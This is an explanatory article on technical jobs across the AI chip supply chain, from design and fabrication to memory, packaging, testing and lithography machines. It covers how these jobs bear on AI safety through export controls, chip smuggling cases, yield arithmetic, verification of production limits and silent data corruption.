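# Technical Jobs in the AI Chip Supply Chain and Their Bearing on AI Safety

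## How are AI chips made, and how can a job in making them affect AI safety?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers train a large model by running thousands of these chips together, often for months, then need more chips to answer users' requests. The computing power available for both purposes is called compute. Few companies can design a leading AI chip, fewer can fabricate one, and only one firm builds the most advanced machines needed for fabrication. The engineers and technicians at these companies therefore have some influence over how much compute exists, who gets it, and whether anyone can check how its owners use it.

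### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia's B300 is a convenient chip to follow. By January 2026 it brought in most of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The B300 began as a design at Nvidia. Chip architects decide how many arithmetic units a chip will have, how data will travel between them and how much memory it will have. Logic designers turn those decisions into circuits using a hardware description language. Verification engineers simulate the circuits to catch mistakes while they are still cheap to correct, and physical design engineers decide where the transistors and wires go. Security architects and firmware engineers also work at this stage, deciding which code the chip will accept when it starts up.

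The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's made up 25.4% (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*). Google designs its TPUs with help from Broadcom and MediaTek. The other large designers are AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia's lead may well narrow. JPMorgan puts Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025 (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*).

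A chip can have billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so designers use electronic design automation software from firms such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. According to the technology news site Wccftech, the software lets them predict a chip's performance and change the design before fabrication, which is expensive. Most jobs at these firms are software jobs for people who understand both algorithms and circuit physics. The firms also employ application engineers, who help customers' design teams. The consultancy Deloitte expected this software to become one of the supply chain's chokepoints by 2026.

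Nvidia owns no factory for the next step, so it uses TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). In its factories, called fabs, TSMC prints the B300's circuits on wafers (discs of silicon) and cuts each wafer into dies, the individual chips. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, lists the Dutch company ASML as their only supplier. Inside the fab, process engineers each look after one family of steps, such as etching or lithography. Integration engineers make the steps work together, yield engineers find out why some dies fail, and equipment engineers keep the machines running with help from the machine makers' field service engineers.

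TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). These totals include cheap, older chips that many foundries can make. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication on the advanced processes that AI chips need.

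A processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so the B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), up from 141 in the older H200. HBM is stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply HBM. They employ process engineers, as foundries do, and specialists in thinning, stacking and wiring the layers. SK Hynix ships more HBM than either rival, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Samsung leads in DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 38% of DRAM revenue, ahead of SK Hynix with 29%, Micron with 21% and the Chinese firm CXMT with 9%, according to The Korea Times'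 *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). CXMT's share is a sign of China's ability to make ordinary memory, but is weak evidence of its ability to make HBM.

Advanced packaging joins logic and memory. TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the processor die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot provide enough connections in such a small space. TSMC packages the leading AI chips itself, while ASE, Amkor and JCET are the main packaging and test companies in the broader market. Packaging engineers deal with warping, heat and failed joints. Test engineers check the dies on the wafer and later the finished packages. LeanSupplAI (2026), a vendor's blog, lists Advantest and Teradyne as suppliers of the test machines. Epoch estimates that a chip's logic die goes through the fab about 16 weeks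 before the chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before.

Other companies then mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Celestica are among the largest, according to *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. These companies need board designers, power and cooling engineers, firmware engineers, and technicians to test each machine.

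Most of the servers end up in the data centres of large American companies, where technicians install and repair them and network and security engineers run the systems around them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity those companies rent abroad. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips and rent almost all their compute from cloud companies.

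The chain is thus narrowest at lithography, advanced fabrication and HBM, and widens again once chips go into servers, which matters for tracking them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to a Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the leak was at "our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

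### The dangers in question

The dangers that "AI safety" covers here include misuse, loss of control and theft of models. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) gives cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and mass surveillance as examples. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot correct or stop it. Theft of models means stealing the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

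The fourth danger is unsafe racing, in which developers or states cut testing short because they fear that a rival will get there first. Politicians who deal with chips often speak in these terms. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, says that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". A job can help with one of the four dangers while adding to another. For example, keeping chips from a rival state might make misuse by that state harder but also make both sides race harder.

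### Why compute is a proposed point of control

Compute, data and algorithms are the three main inputs to an AI model. Anyone who gains access to data and algorithms can copy them, but a chip is a physical object that many people cannot use at once, and it comes from a small number of sources. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, based his case for governing AI through compute on this difference. A government could require every developer of the most capable models to follow safety rules as a condition of getting chips.

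The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes much the same case in *AI hardware*, its guide for would-be specialists. Chips are necessary, because general-purpose processors are far too slow and costly for training a frontier model. They are physical, and a large cluster of them draws so much power that it is hard to hide. Few firms make them. They can also be counted, at least in bulk, and there is good evidence for this claim. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world's stock from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into "H100-equivalents" by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second with the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026 the world total was above 15 million, with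 a power demand of more than 10 gigawatts. The top of a typical range in Epoch's estimates is about twice the bottom, but outsiders working from public documents can evidently get the scale right.

Sales figures don't show who has the chips, and CNAS pointed out in 2024 that neither exporters nor American officials could reliably tell who held a chip after export. Heim argued that access is somewhat easier to control through the cloud, because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government can do little about a chip that has already left the country. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a rule that bound only those five would cover a large part of it.

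The more basic objection is that a given capability requires less compute as algorithms improve. To keep that capability out of reach, controls must then cover ever smaller quantities of chips, which burdens more and more harmless users. An estimate in the interview with Heim, made some years ago, was that a home computer might be able to do what once took a supercomputer in perhaps a decade or two. Heim speculated that the leading developers would still have far more compute than everyone else, and so better models, which they might use to defend against whatever others built. The argument for control through compute is strongest for the newest and largest models, and only for as long as these need very many chips.

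### Export controls

Governments already exert control through chips, chiefly by means of export controls, laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, technology or services abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of these controls. In October 2022 it began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China and for equipment to make them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The rules apply above certain performance levels and cover chips made abroad if they contain American components or were made with American tools or software. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not freely supply. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. In December 2025 President Trump announced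 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government, and in January 2026 BIS began to review such sales case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). By December 2026, however, a new BIS rule had added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and required data centres to report who rents their compute, according to 聯合新聞網, and Congress was considering further bills.

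### Four routes from a job to a safety outcome

Workers in this supply chain can affect the four dangers by building ways to verify or limit how people use chips, influencing who gets chips, protecting hardware and models from theft or sabotage, or changing how fast compute grows.

Hardware security engineers, firmware engineers and cryptographers do most of the work of building ways to verify or limit how chips are used. They develop hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its enclosure that help to check or enforce a rule. One that CNAS describes would show roughly where a chip is from how quickly it answers a signal. Another would cap the number of chips able to exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could not link them into a cluster fit for frontier training. A third would make a chip slow down or stop when its licence ran out. Many AI chips already have some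 of the underlying parts, such as checks on firmware and attestation (a signed statement of what a chip is and which firmware it runs). These parts are not robust enough, though, because commercial security features seldom have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A state or a smuggler's customer could be such an attacker. Heim found policymakers too ready to assume that a rule in hardware would work, and advised reusing mechanisms that had already survived years of attack.

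Who obtains chips depends on a different set of people: compliance staff, sales engineers, customs and licensing officials, and investigators who look for diversion, the movement of a controlled product to a user or country not authorised to receive it. One decision inside a company can matter a good deal. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate committee that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre operator, on a no-sale list after Nvidia met obstacles in inspecting some shipments. Huang also said that Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating. Huang promised a new chief compliance officer and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, so there will be more such jobs.

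People disagree about whether denying chips to a rival reduces risk. Senator Pete Ricketts called it "essential to our national security" in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025), while Huang argued in Washington that same week that restricting Nvidia's sales to China would only benefit Chinese firms such as Huawei. Epoch's ownership data partly support each side. China's share of world AI compute has shrunk, as supporters of the controls would hope, but Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications, as Nvidia warned. Both sides are arguing about national advantage, though, and the effect on AI risk is a separate question. A smaller Chinese share might reduce that risk if the leading developers used a longer lead to test their systems more carefully, but could increase it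 if China decided it had to catch up no matter what, or if very few people ended up with great power. 80,000 Hours lists geopolitical tension and concentration of power among the ways this work could do harm.

Protection against theft and sabotage is less contentious. Security engineers at chip companies and data centres try to stop outsiders from reading model weights while a chip processes them. Others look for hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a chip's circuits. A thief who takes the weights also avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run the model, which defeats much of the purpose of export controls. CNAS adds that hardware-enabled mechanisms would have to resist largely the same attackers, so research on either problem tends to help with the other.

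Most jobs in the chain affect AI safety by the remaining route, changing how fast compute grows, whether or not the people in them think about safety. The size of the effect depends on which component is scarce. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic, but more than 90% of its HBM and CoWoS packaging on one Epoch estimate, or 80–85% of the packaging on another. An AI chip designer that ran short of logic wafers could outbid a phone maker for them, but other buyers had far less packaging or HBM to give up. So an engineer who raised output of either that year probably added more to AI compute than an equally good one in a logic fab.

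The scarcest component also changes over time. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and the shortage moved to HBM, where Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027. Advanced logic may become scarcer next, as newer AI chips move to the 3-nanometre process. For now, the leading AI developers can grow faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch expects that within a few years they may hold so much of the stock that their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make. Work on the scarcest component would then affect the pace of frontier AI more directly. 80,000 Hours lists faster AI progress from cheaper or better chips among the possible harms of a career in hardware.

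## What do fabrication, packaging and test engineers do that matters for AI safety?

Engineers in fabs, memory plants and packaging lines affect AI safety mostly by changing how many AI chips the industry can make. Together they have a large effect on output, though almost any one engineer has only a small effect. They also keep records that an outsider could use to work out how many chips a factory made, of what kind and for whom. Governments would need those records if they ever agreed to limit chip production. Export controls already depend on them, and Huawei may have obtained millions of dies because one foundry failed to detect a customer's deception.

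### From a new process to a working wafer

Process integration engineers manage the whole sequence of hundreds of steps that turns a blank wafer into finished circuits. A change to one step can spoil another. For example, more heat might improve a new layer but blur the layers beneath it. To test a change, the engineer applies it to half of a batch of wafers, waits weeks for the batch to come out of the fab, and compares electrical measurements from the two halves.

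Metrology engineers use electron microscopes and reflected light during fabrication to check how wide the lines are, how thick each film is, and how accurately each layer sits on the one below. Yield engineers map the failed dies on the wafer and look for patterns that suggest a cause. A ring of dead dies near the edge may point to a chamber that etches unevenly, and a repeated scratch may point to a robot arm.

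Each of these engineers has only a weak link to safety, because a large fab employs thousands of people and the same process makes phone processors as well as AI chips. Metrology skills could also help an inspector tell which process made a chip. Teardown companies, which cut chips open and photograph the layers, already sell this kind of analysis, mostly to firms studying a competitor.

### What a better yield is worth

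A 300 mm wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The wafer has the area of about 88 such dies, but about 24 are lost because rectangles don't fit neatly against its curved edge.

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. The chance that a die escapes them all is then given by the Poisson formula:

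yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, an 800-square-millimetre (8-square-centimetre) die has 0.8 defects on average, so the yield is exp(−0.8), or 45%, which gives about 29 good dies per wafer. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 67%, or about 43 good dies. Halving the defect density therefore raises output by almost half without new machines. The same change would raise the yield of a 1-square-centimetre die only from 90% to 95%, so yield engineers matter more for large AI chips than for small chips made on the same process.

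Real defects tend to cluster, so several often ruin the same die and leave its neighbours intact. A common correction for moderate clustering raises the two results to about 33 and 44. Neither calculation accounts for dies that have no defect but run too slowly or use too much power.

Designers recover many damaged dies by selling chips with some cores disabled. An AI chip repeats the same block of circuits many times, so it can lose a few blocks and still work. Nvidia's full H100 design has 144 such blocks, and the standard data-centre version has 132 switched on. Suppose such blocks fill 80% of our 800-square-millimetre die, with enough spares to cover any likely number of faults. Then only a defect in the remaining 1.6 square centimetres ruins the die. At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, the usable share is exp(−0.16), or 85%, which gives about 55 dies instead of 29. Halving the defect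 density would then add only four or five more.

"Yield" can mean 45% or 85% for the same wafer, depending on whether the speaker counts perfect dies or saleable ones. The same ambiguity affects reported yields at Chinese fabs that work with older machines. Because some imperfect dies can still be sold, yield engineers add less to AI compute than the simple formula suggests, at least once a process has matured. Early in a process's life, when defects are many times more common, a good team can make a much larger difference.

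### Why memory and packaging hold up the rest

High-bandwidth memory has a yield problem of its own. Its makers grind memory dies thin, run vertical copper connections through them, and bond them in a stack. The B300 has eight such stacks, each with twelve layers. If each layer has a 99% chance of bonding properly, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work (0.99¹²). At 99.5% per layer, about 94% will. Memory engineers spend much of their time on such small gains, which matter more as stacks get taller.

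Packaging engineers then join the memory stacks to the processor dies. The materials expand by different amounts when heated, so a package can warp and break some of its thousands of tiny joints. A failure at this stage is expensive because it usually wastes everything already in the package, which in a B300 is two processor dies and eight memory stacks.

Test engineers try to catch bad parts before they are packaged. They write the patterns of signals that a tester sends through fine needles into each die on the wafer, and they decide what counts as a pass. If each of the ten main parts in a package still had a 1% chance of being faulty after testing, about 10% of finished packages would fail for that reason alone. Test engineers test the finished package again at high and low temperatures and at full speed, and sort the chips into grades. They also permanently write a serial number into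 each chip and, for some chips, secret keys.

When memory and packaging are scarce, as in 2025, gains in these areas lead directly to more AI chips, for better or worse. Test engineers also affect supply, but their work matters more for verification and security than most of their colleagues' work does, because other people's checks rely on the chip identities and records that test engineers create.

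### How analysts estimate the output of AI chips

To estimate how many AI chips the industry can make, an analyst needs to calculate how many chips the supply of each scarce input would allow and take the smallest number. The supplies in this example are invented, but the chip has two processor dies and eight memory stacks, like the B300.

| Input | Supply in one month | Chips it would allow |
|---|---|---|
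| Processor dies | 10,000 wafers with 55 usable dies each | 275,000 |
| Memory | 1.6 million stacks | 200,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 15,000 wafers with room for 15 chips each | 225,000 |

Memory supply limits output here. If 95% of packages survive assembly, the month's output is 190,000 chips. A yield engineer who gets five more dies from every logic wafer does not increase that output. A packaging engineer who raises the survival rate from 95% to 97% adds 4,000 chips because fewer memory stacks are wasted, even though packaging capacity is not the constraint.

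Foundries and memory makers publish few of these inputs. Analysts infer wafer starts from capacity announcements, equipment purchases and revenue divided by a guessed price. They take yields from industry contacts or from the defect densities that foundries occasionally disclose. They also have to guess how much capacity each customer has booked, and allow for the months between starting a wafer and shipping the finished chip. These errors multiply, so if the figures for wafers, yield and the customer's share are each 20% too high, the estimate is 73% too high. Careful analysts therefore compare the result with the chip designer's reported sales, which come from separate records.

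80,000 Hours lists mapping the supply chain and forecasting the cost-effectiveness of AI chips among the tasks for hardware experts. Former fab engineers are useful in this work because they can tell when a claimed yield is implausible. In mid-2023, 80,000 Hours counted only about 3 to 12 full-time equivalents forecasting chip cost-effectiveness out of concern about existential risk. The count is old, but it suggests that one competent analyst could do more for safety than one more engineer on a production line.

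### Could inspectors check a limit on chip production?

States might agree to limit how many AI chips each of them makes, or to declare every chip so that others can check how its owner uses it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They assume, pessimistically, that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they do, counting chips at the factory becomes more attractive, because there are far fewer advanced fabs than data centres.

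Inspectors could measure the inputs that analysts have to guess. A fab's production software logs each batch of wafers at each step, along with the photomasks used. A photomask is the plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and a full set of masks identifies a design. Inspectors could use these logs to count the wafers started for each design. Test records would show how many dies passed, and scrap records would show what happened to the rest. Memory deliveries and packaging orders would provide a separate count. Lithography machines also keep logs. If a design needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer, 10,000 wafers should leave 200,000 exposures in those logs.

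A modest number of good dies would probably be the easiest thing to hide. A fab that runs 10,000 wafers a month and gets 55 usable dies from each could report 52, well within normal variation, and leave 30,000 dies a month unreported, enough for 15,000 two-die chips. To catch this, inspectors would need test results for individual dies, and would have to watch the fab destroy the rejects or count them afterwards. They could also look for the 120,000 memory stacks a month that the missing chips would need. A government that controlled both the fab and the memory plant could falsify both sets of records, which is harder when the suppliers are in different countries.

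Other deceptions would require different checks. A fab might register an AI chip as a networking chip, so an inspector would need to compare some finished dies with the declared design. It might send bare dies to an undeclared packaging plant. A state might build a secret fab, although it would struggle to equip one for the most advanced processes without ASML. Chips stockpiled before the agreement would not appear in production records.

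Harack and colleagues write that new verification methods helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Under it, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Chips are much harder to monitor this way because one person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which could hold nearly 1,400 usable dies.

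Secrecy would be the other major obstacle. Inspectors would not need to know the temperatures, gases and timings in a fab's recipes, but they could hardly check its output without learning its yield, which is also a valuable trade secret. More generally, a state may feel less secure if it reveals enough to prove that it is complying, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Engineers could reduce the conflict by designing records that reveal totals but keep the details sealed unless a total fails to add up. No such agreement exists yet, and 80,000 Hours describes work for auditing organisations in a future compute governance programme as speculative. For now, process and test engineers who want to do this work can build the relevant skills but will find few employers who want them.

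### How a foundry screens customers and designs

However, foundries already have to judge whether a customer is telling the truth about a chip. Compliance staff check the customer's name, address, owners and business partners against government lists. They should also ask questions when a young company places a very large order that doesn't match its finances. Design-support engineers check that the fab can make the patterns in the layout file the customer submits for fabrication, and they learn the size of the die and which process it needs. They may also recognise the circuits that connect a processor to high-bandwidth memory.

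It is still difficult to tell from a layout how powerful the finished product will be, because speed depends partly on choices the customer makes later, such as the clock rate and how many dies go into one package. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), contracts could also forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design file. Checking the customer also has limits. CNAS notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose it.

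In October 2024 the Canadian teardown company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced fabrication in 2020. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-hardware maker Bitmain, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. TSMC had also alerted the American government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

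In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated that TSMC had made almost three million dies matching Sophgo's order and that these had probably reached Huawei. At 30 to 60 usable dies per wafer, that would be 50,000 to 100,000 wafers. Public evidence does not show how the dies travelled or what anyone at TSMC suspected. But if Heim's outside estimate is roughly right, a sceptical engineer or compliance officer on the Sophgo account could have had more effect on who holds AI compute than almost anyone working on yield.

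### The American foundry rule

In January 2025 BIS added 16 entities, including Sophgo, to the Entity List and changed what a foundry must assume about an order. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It had since found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and that a customer could keep a die under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

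Under the new rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip. They then need whatever licence applies to such chips, unless they can overcome the presumption.

A foundry can do so by showing that the designer qualifies as trusted under BIS rules. BIS initially listed 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Apple. Companies based in Taiwan or certain other, mostly allied countries could count as "authorized" without being on the list if they had no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country and agreed to have the foundry report on them. For these customers, the foundry completes a vetting form and tells BIS every quarter what it sold them. Warning signs on the form include a freight forwarder named as the final destination and a buyer who seems to be paying too much.

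Alternatively, the company that packages the chip can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That company must be the foundry itself or one of 24 approved packaging companies, and it must do the packaging outside China and the other embargoed countries. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

To make this test practical, BIS lets companies estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, 300 square millimetres of silicon reaches the 30 billion threshold. A 16-nanometre process fits about 30 million, so even the largest die a lithography machine can print, about 858 square millimetres, stays below the threshold. Two such dies in one package would exceed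 it, which is why the count covers the whole package and why it matters that packaging engineers report it honestly.

The rule would probably have stopped an order like Sophgo's even if nobody had discovered a connection to Huawei. A Chinese designer that was not on the approved list and wanted large dies on a 7-nanometre process could not easily have overcome the presumption. The rule is weaker against a front company in Taiwan or an allied country, because "authorized" status depends partly on who the parent company really is, and a foundry's staff still have to find that out.

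BIS has since both relaxed and tightened the rule. Starting on 13 April 2026, companies were going to have to apply for approval before claiming authorized status, and could then claim it for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, told S&P Global that the extension kept the status quo for designers in allied countries. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a member of the House of Representatives was calling for the government to enforce the rule.

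BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules when it took effect on 19 November 2026. It repeals the separate AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but keeps the foundry presumption and closes some of the ways around it. Designers based in China or many other countries that BIS considers risky, or with parent companies there, can no longer rely on a packaging company's transistor count. They must be approved or authorized, as The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) explains. Foundries must also check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

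The controls also affect harmless products. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based in Israel cannot be authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea about the effect on Samsung's foundry and local packaging companies. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had held some shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* repeated the report and treated the 16/14-nanometre presumption as new, although it dates from January 2025. TSMC had not confirmed the pause when The Vanguard USA covered it. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change again.

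As a result, engineers do more work in which their technical judgement decides whether a chip ships. Someone has to calculate the transistor count, confirm what went into the package, and notice when a supposed phone processor has the layout of an AI accelerator. Among fabrication and packaging jobs, these currently have the clearest link to who gets AI chips.

### When a faulty chip gives no sign

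Test engineers also have to worry about silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The cause may be a tiny defect that causes errors only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain numbers. The defect may also develop with age, after the chip has passed all its tests. Error-correcting codes protect data stored in memory, but they generally do not check the chip's arithmetic.

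In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Facebook describe a processor core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. Software used the result as a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and lost the data. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Google engineers, reports a few such faulty cores per several thousand machines.

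Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even rare faults turn up. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training to silent data corruption. Google's first technical report on its Gemini models (2023) gives an expected rate of one event affecting training every week or two. Meta's count includes only the cases its engineers detected.

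Test engineers can catch more faulty chips before shipment by running real AI calculations for longer, across a wider range of temperatures and voltages. Time on the testing machines is expensive, so engineers must decide which tests find the most faults per minute. They can also study chips that customers return and add the pattern that exposed the fault to the factory's tests. Data-centre operators can repeat such tests during maintenance, since some faults appear only after months of use.

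Software can check results while a model runs. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. If A times B gives C, then multiplying the column sums of A by B should give the column sums of C. For grids with n rows and n columns, this check needs on the order of n² operations, while the multiplication usually needs n³, so the check adds little work when n is large. Because AI chips round their numbers, the software has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss small errors.

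The link from this to AI safety is fairly weak. Corruption can waste a training run or distort a safety test, but most of the harm documented so far is lost data, time and money. It could matter more for checking whether developers comply with rules on training. One proposal is to have an inspector re-run recorded pieces of a training run and compare the results. A faulty chip could make an honest developer's record look false, and a dishonest developer could blame a mismatch on a faulty chip. Inspectors would need to know how often chips of a given type make such errors, and test engineers are best placed to measure that.

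## Why do the people who build and service chipmaking machines matter?

A fab's engineers can improve a process only as far as their machines allow, and other companies build those machines. ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, also sends engineers into its customers' fabs to keep its machines running. Their work adds to the world's supply of AI chips at TSMC and helps SMIC make Huawei's AI processors on older equipment in China. American lawmakers therefore want to restrict the servicing of machines in China as well as their sale. China is also trying to build its own machines, partly with the help of former ASML engineers.

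### What the machines do

Fabs build a chip in layers, and most layers pass through four kinds of machine. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or other material, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. The fab then adds a light-sensitive coating, and a lithography machine, or scanner, projects a reduced image of the photomask onto it. Developing the coating washes part of it away and leaves the pattern. An etching machine removes the film wherever the coating no longer protects it, usually with an electrically charged gas. Inspection machines check for particles, broken lines and misplaced patterns before the next layer hides them.

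Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are among the main makers of deposition and etching machines. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection. The designers at these firms are mostly physicists, chemists, optical and mechanical engineers, and programmers. One improvement to a machine can reach every advanced fab within a few years, so a designer may affect more chips than an engineer at a single fab, but has little say over what those chips are used for or who gets them.

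### How a fab can do without EUV

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its lenses or mirrors can gather. In theory, the smallest possible distance from one line to the next, called the pitch, is:

smallest pitch = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Engineers call them immersion machines because they keep a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their limit is about 71 nanometres, or nearly 80 in practice because a fab needs some margin. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With the usual aperture of 0.33, its limit is about 20 nanometres, or roughly 30 in practice.

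The densest wiring on a typical 7-nanometre chip has a pitch of about 40 nanometres (the "7" is a trade name, not a measurement). A DUV machine cannot print that in one exposure, but it can print every second line. The fab etches those lines, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Another method relies more on deposition and etching. The fab prints lines 80 nanometres apart, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls for every line it printed. Repeating the process on those walls gives four for every printed line.

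Each extra step takes time and can go wrong. If the second set of lines lands 3 nanometres out of place, a 20-nanometre gap becomes 17 nanometres on one side and 23 on the other. Small errors like this add up over many layers, according to the December 2026 VietTimes article *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*. Repeated exposure also works the machines harder and wears them out faster, so a fab without EUV needs more maintenance.

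SMIC used this approach for the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, and now uses it for AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times. If defects fell at random, that would mean about four times as many fatal defects per die. The estimate is informal, and the two figures may not refer to dies of the same size. Yield also doesn't account for the extra scanner time each wafer needs. If the extra exposures halved the number of wafers a fab could process, and yield also halved, the same scanners would produce a quarter as many good dies.

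China's chipmakers may be close to the limit of the method. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that "they are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. But they are still extending the method to other products. In September 2026 the memory maker CXMT began mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM without EUV, according to VietTimes.

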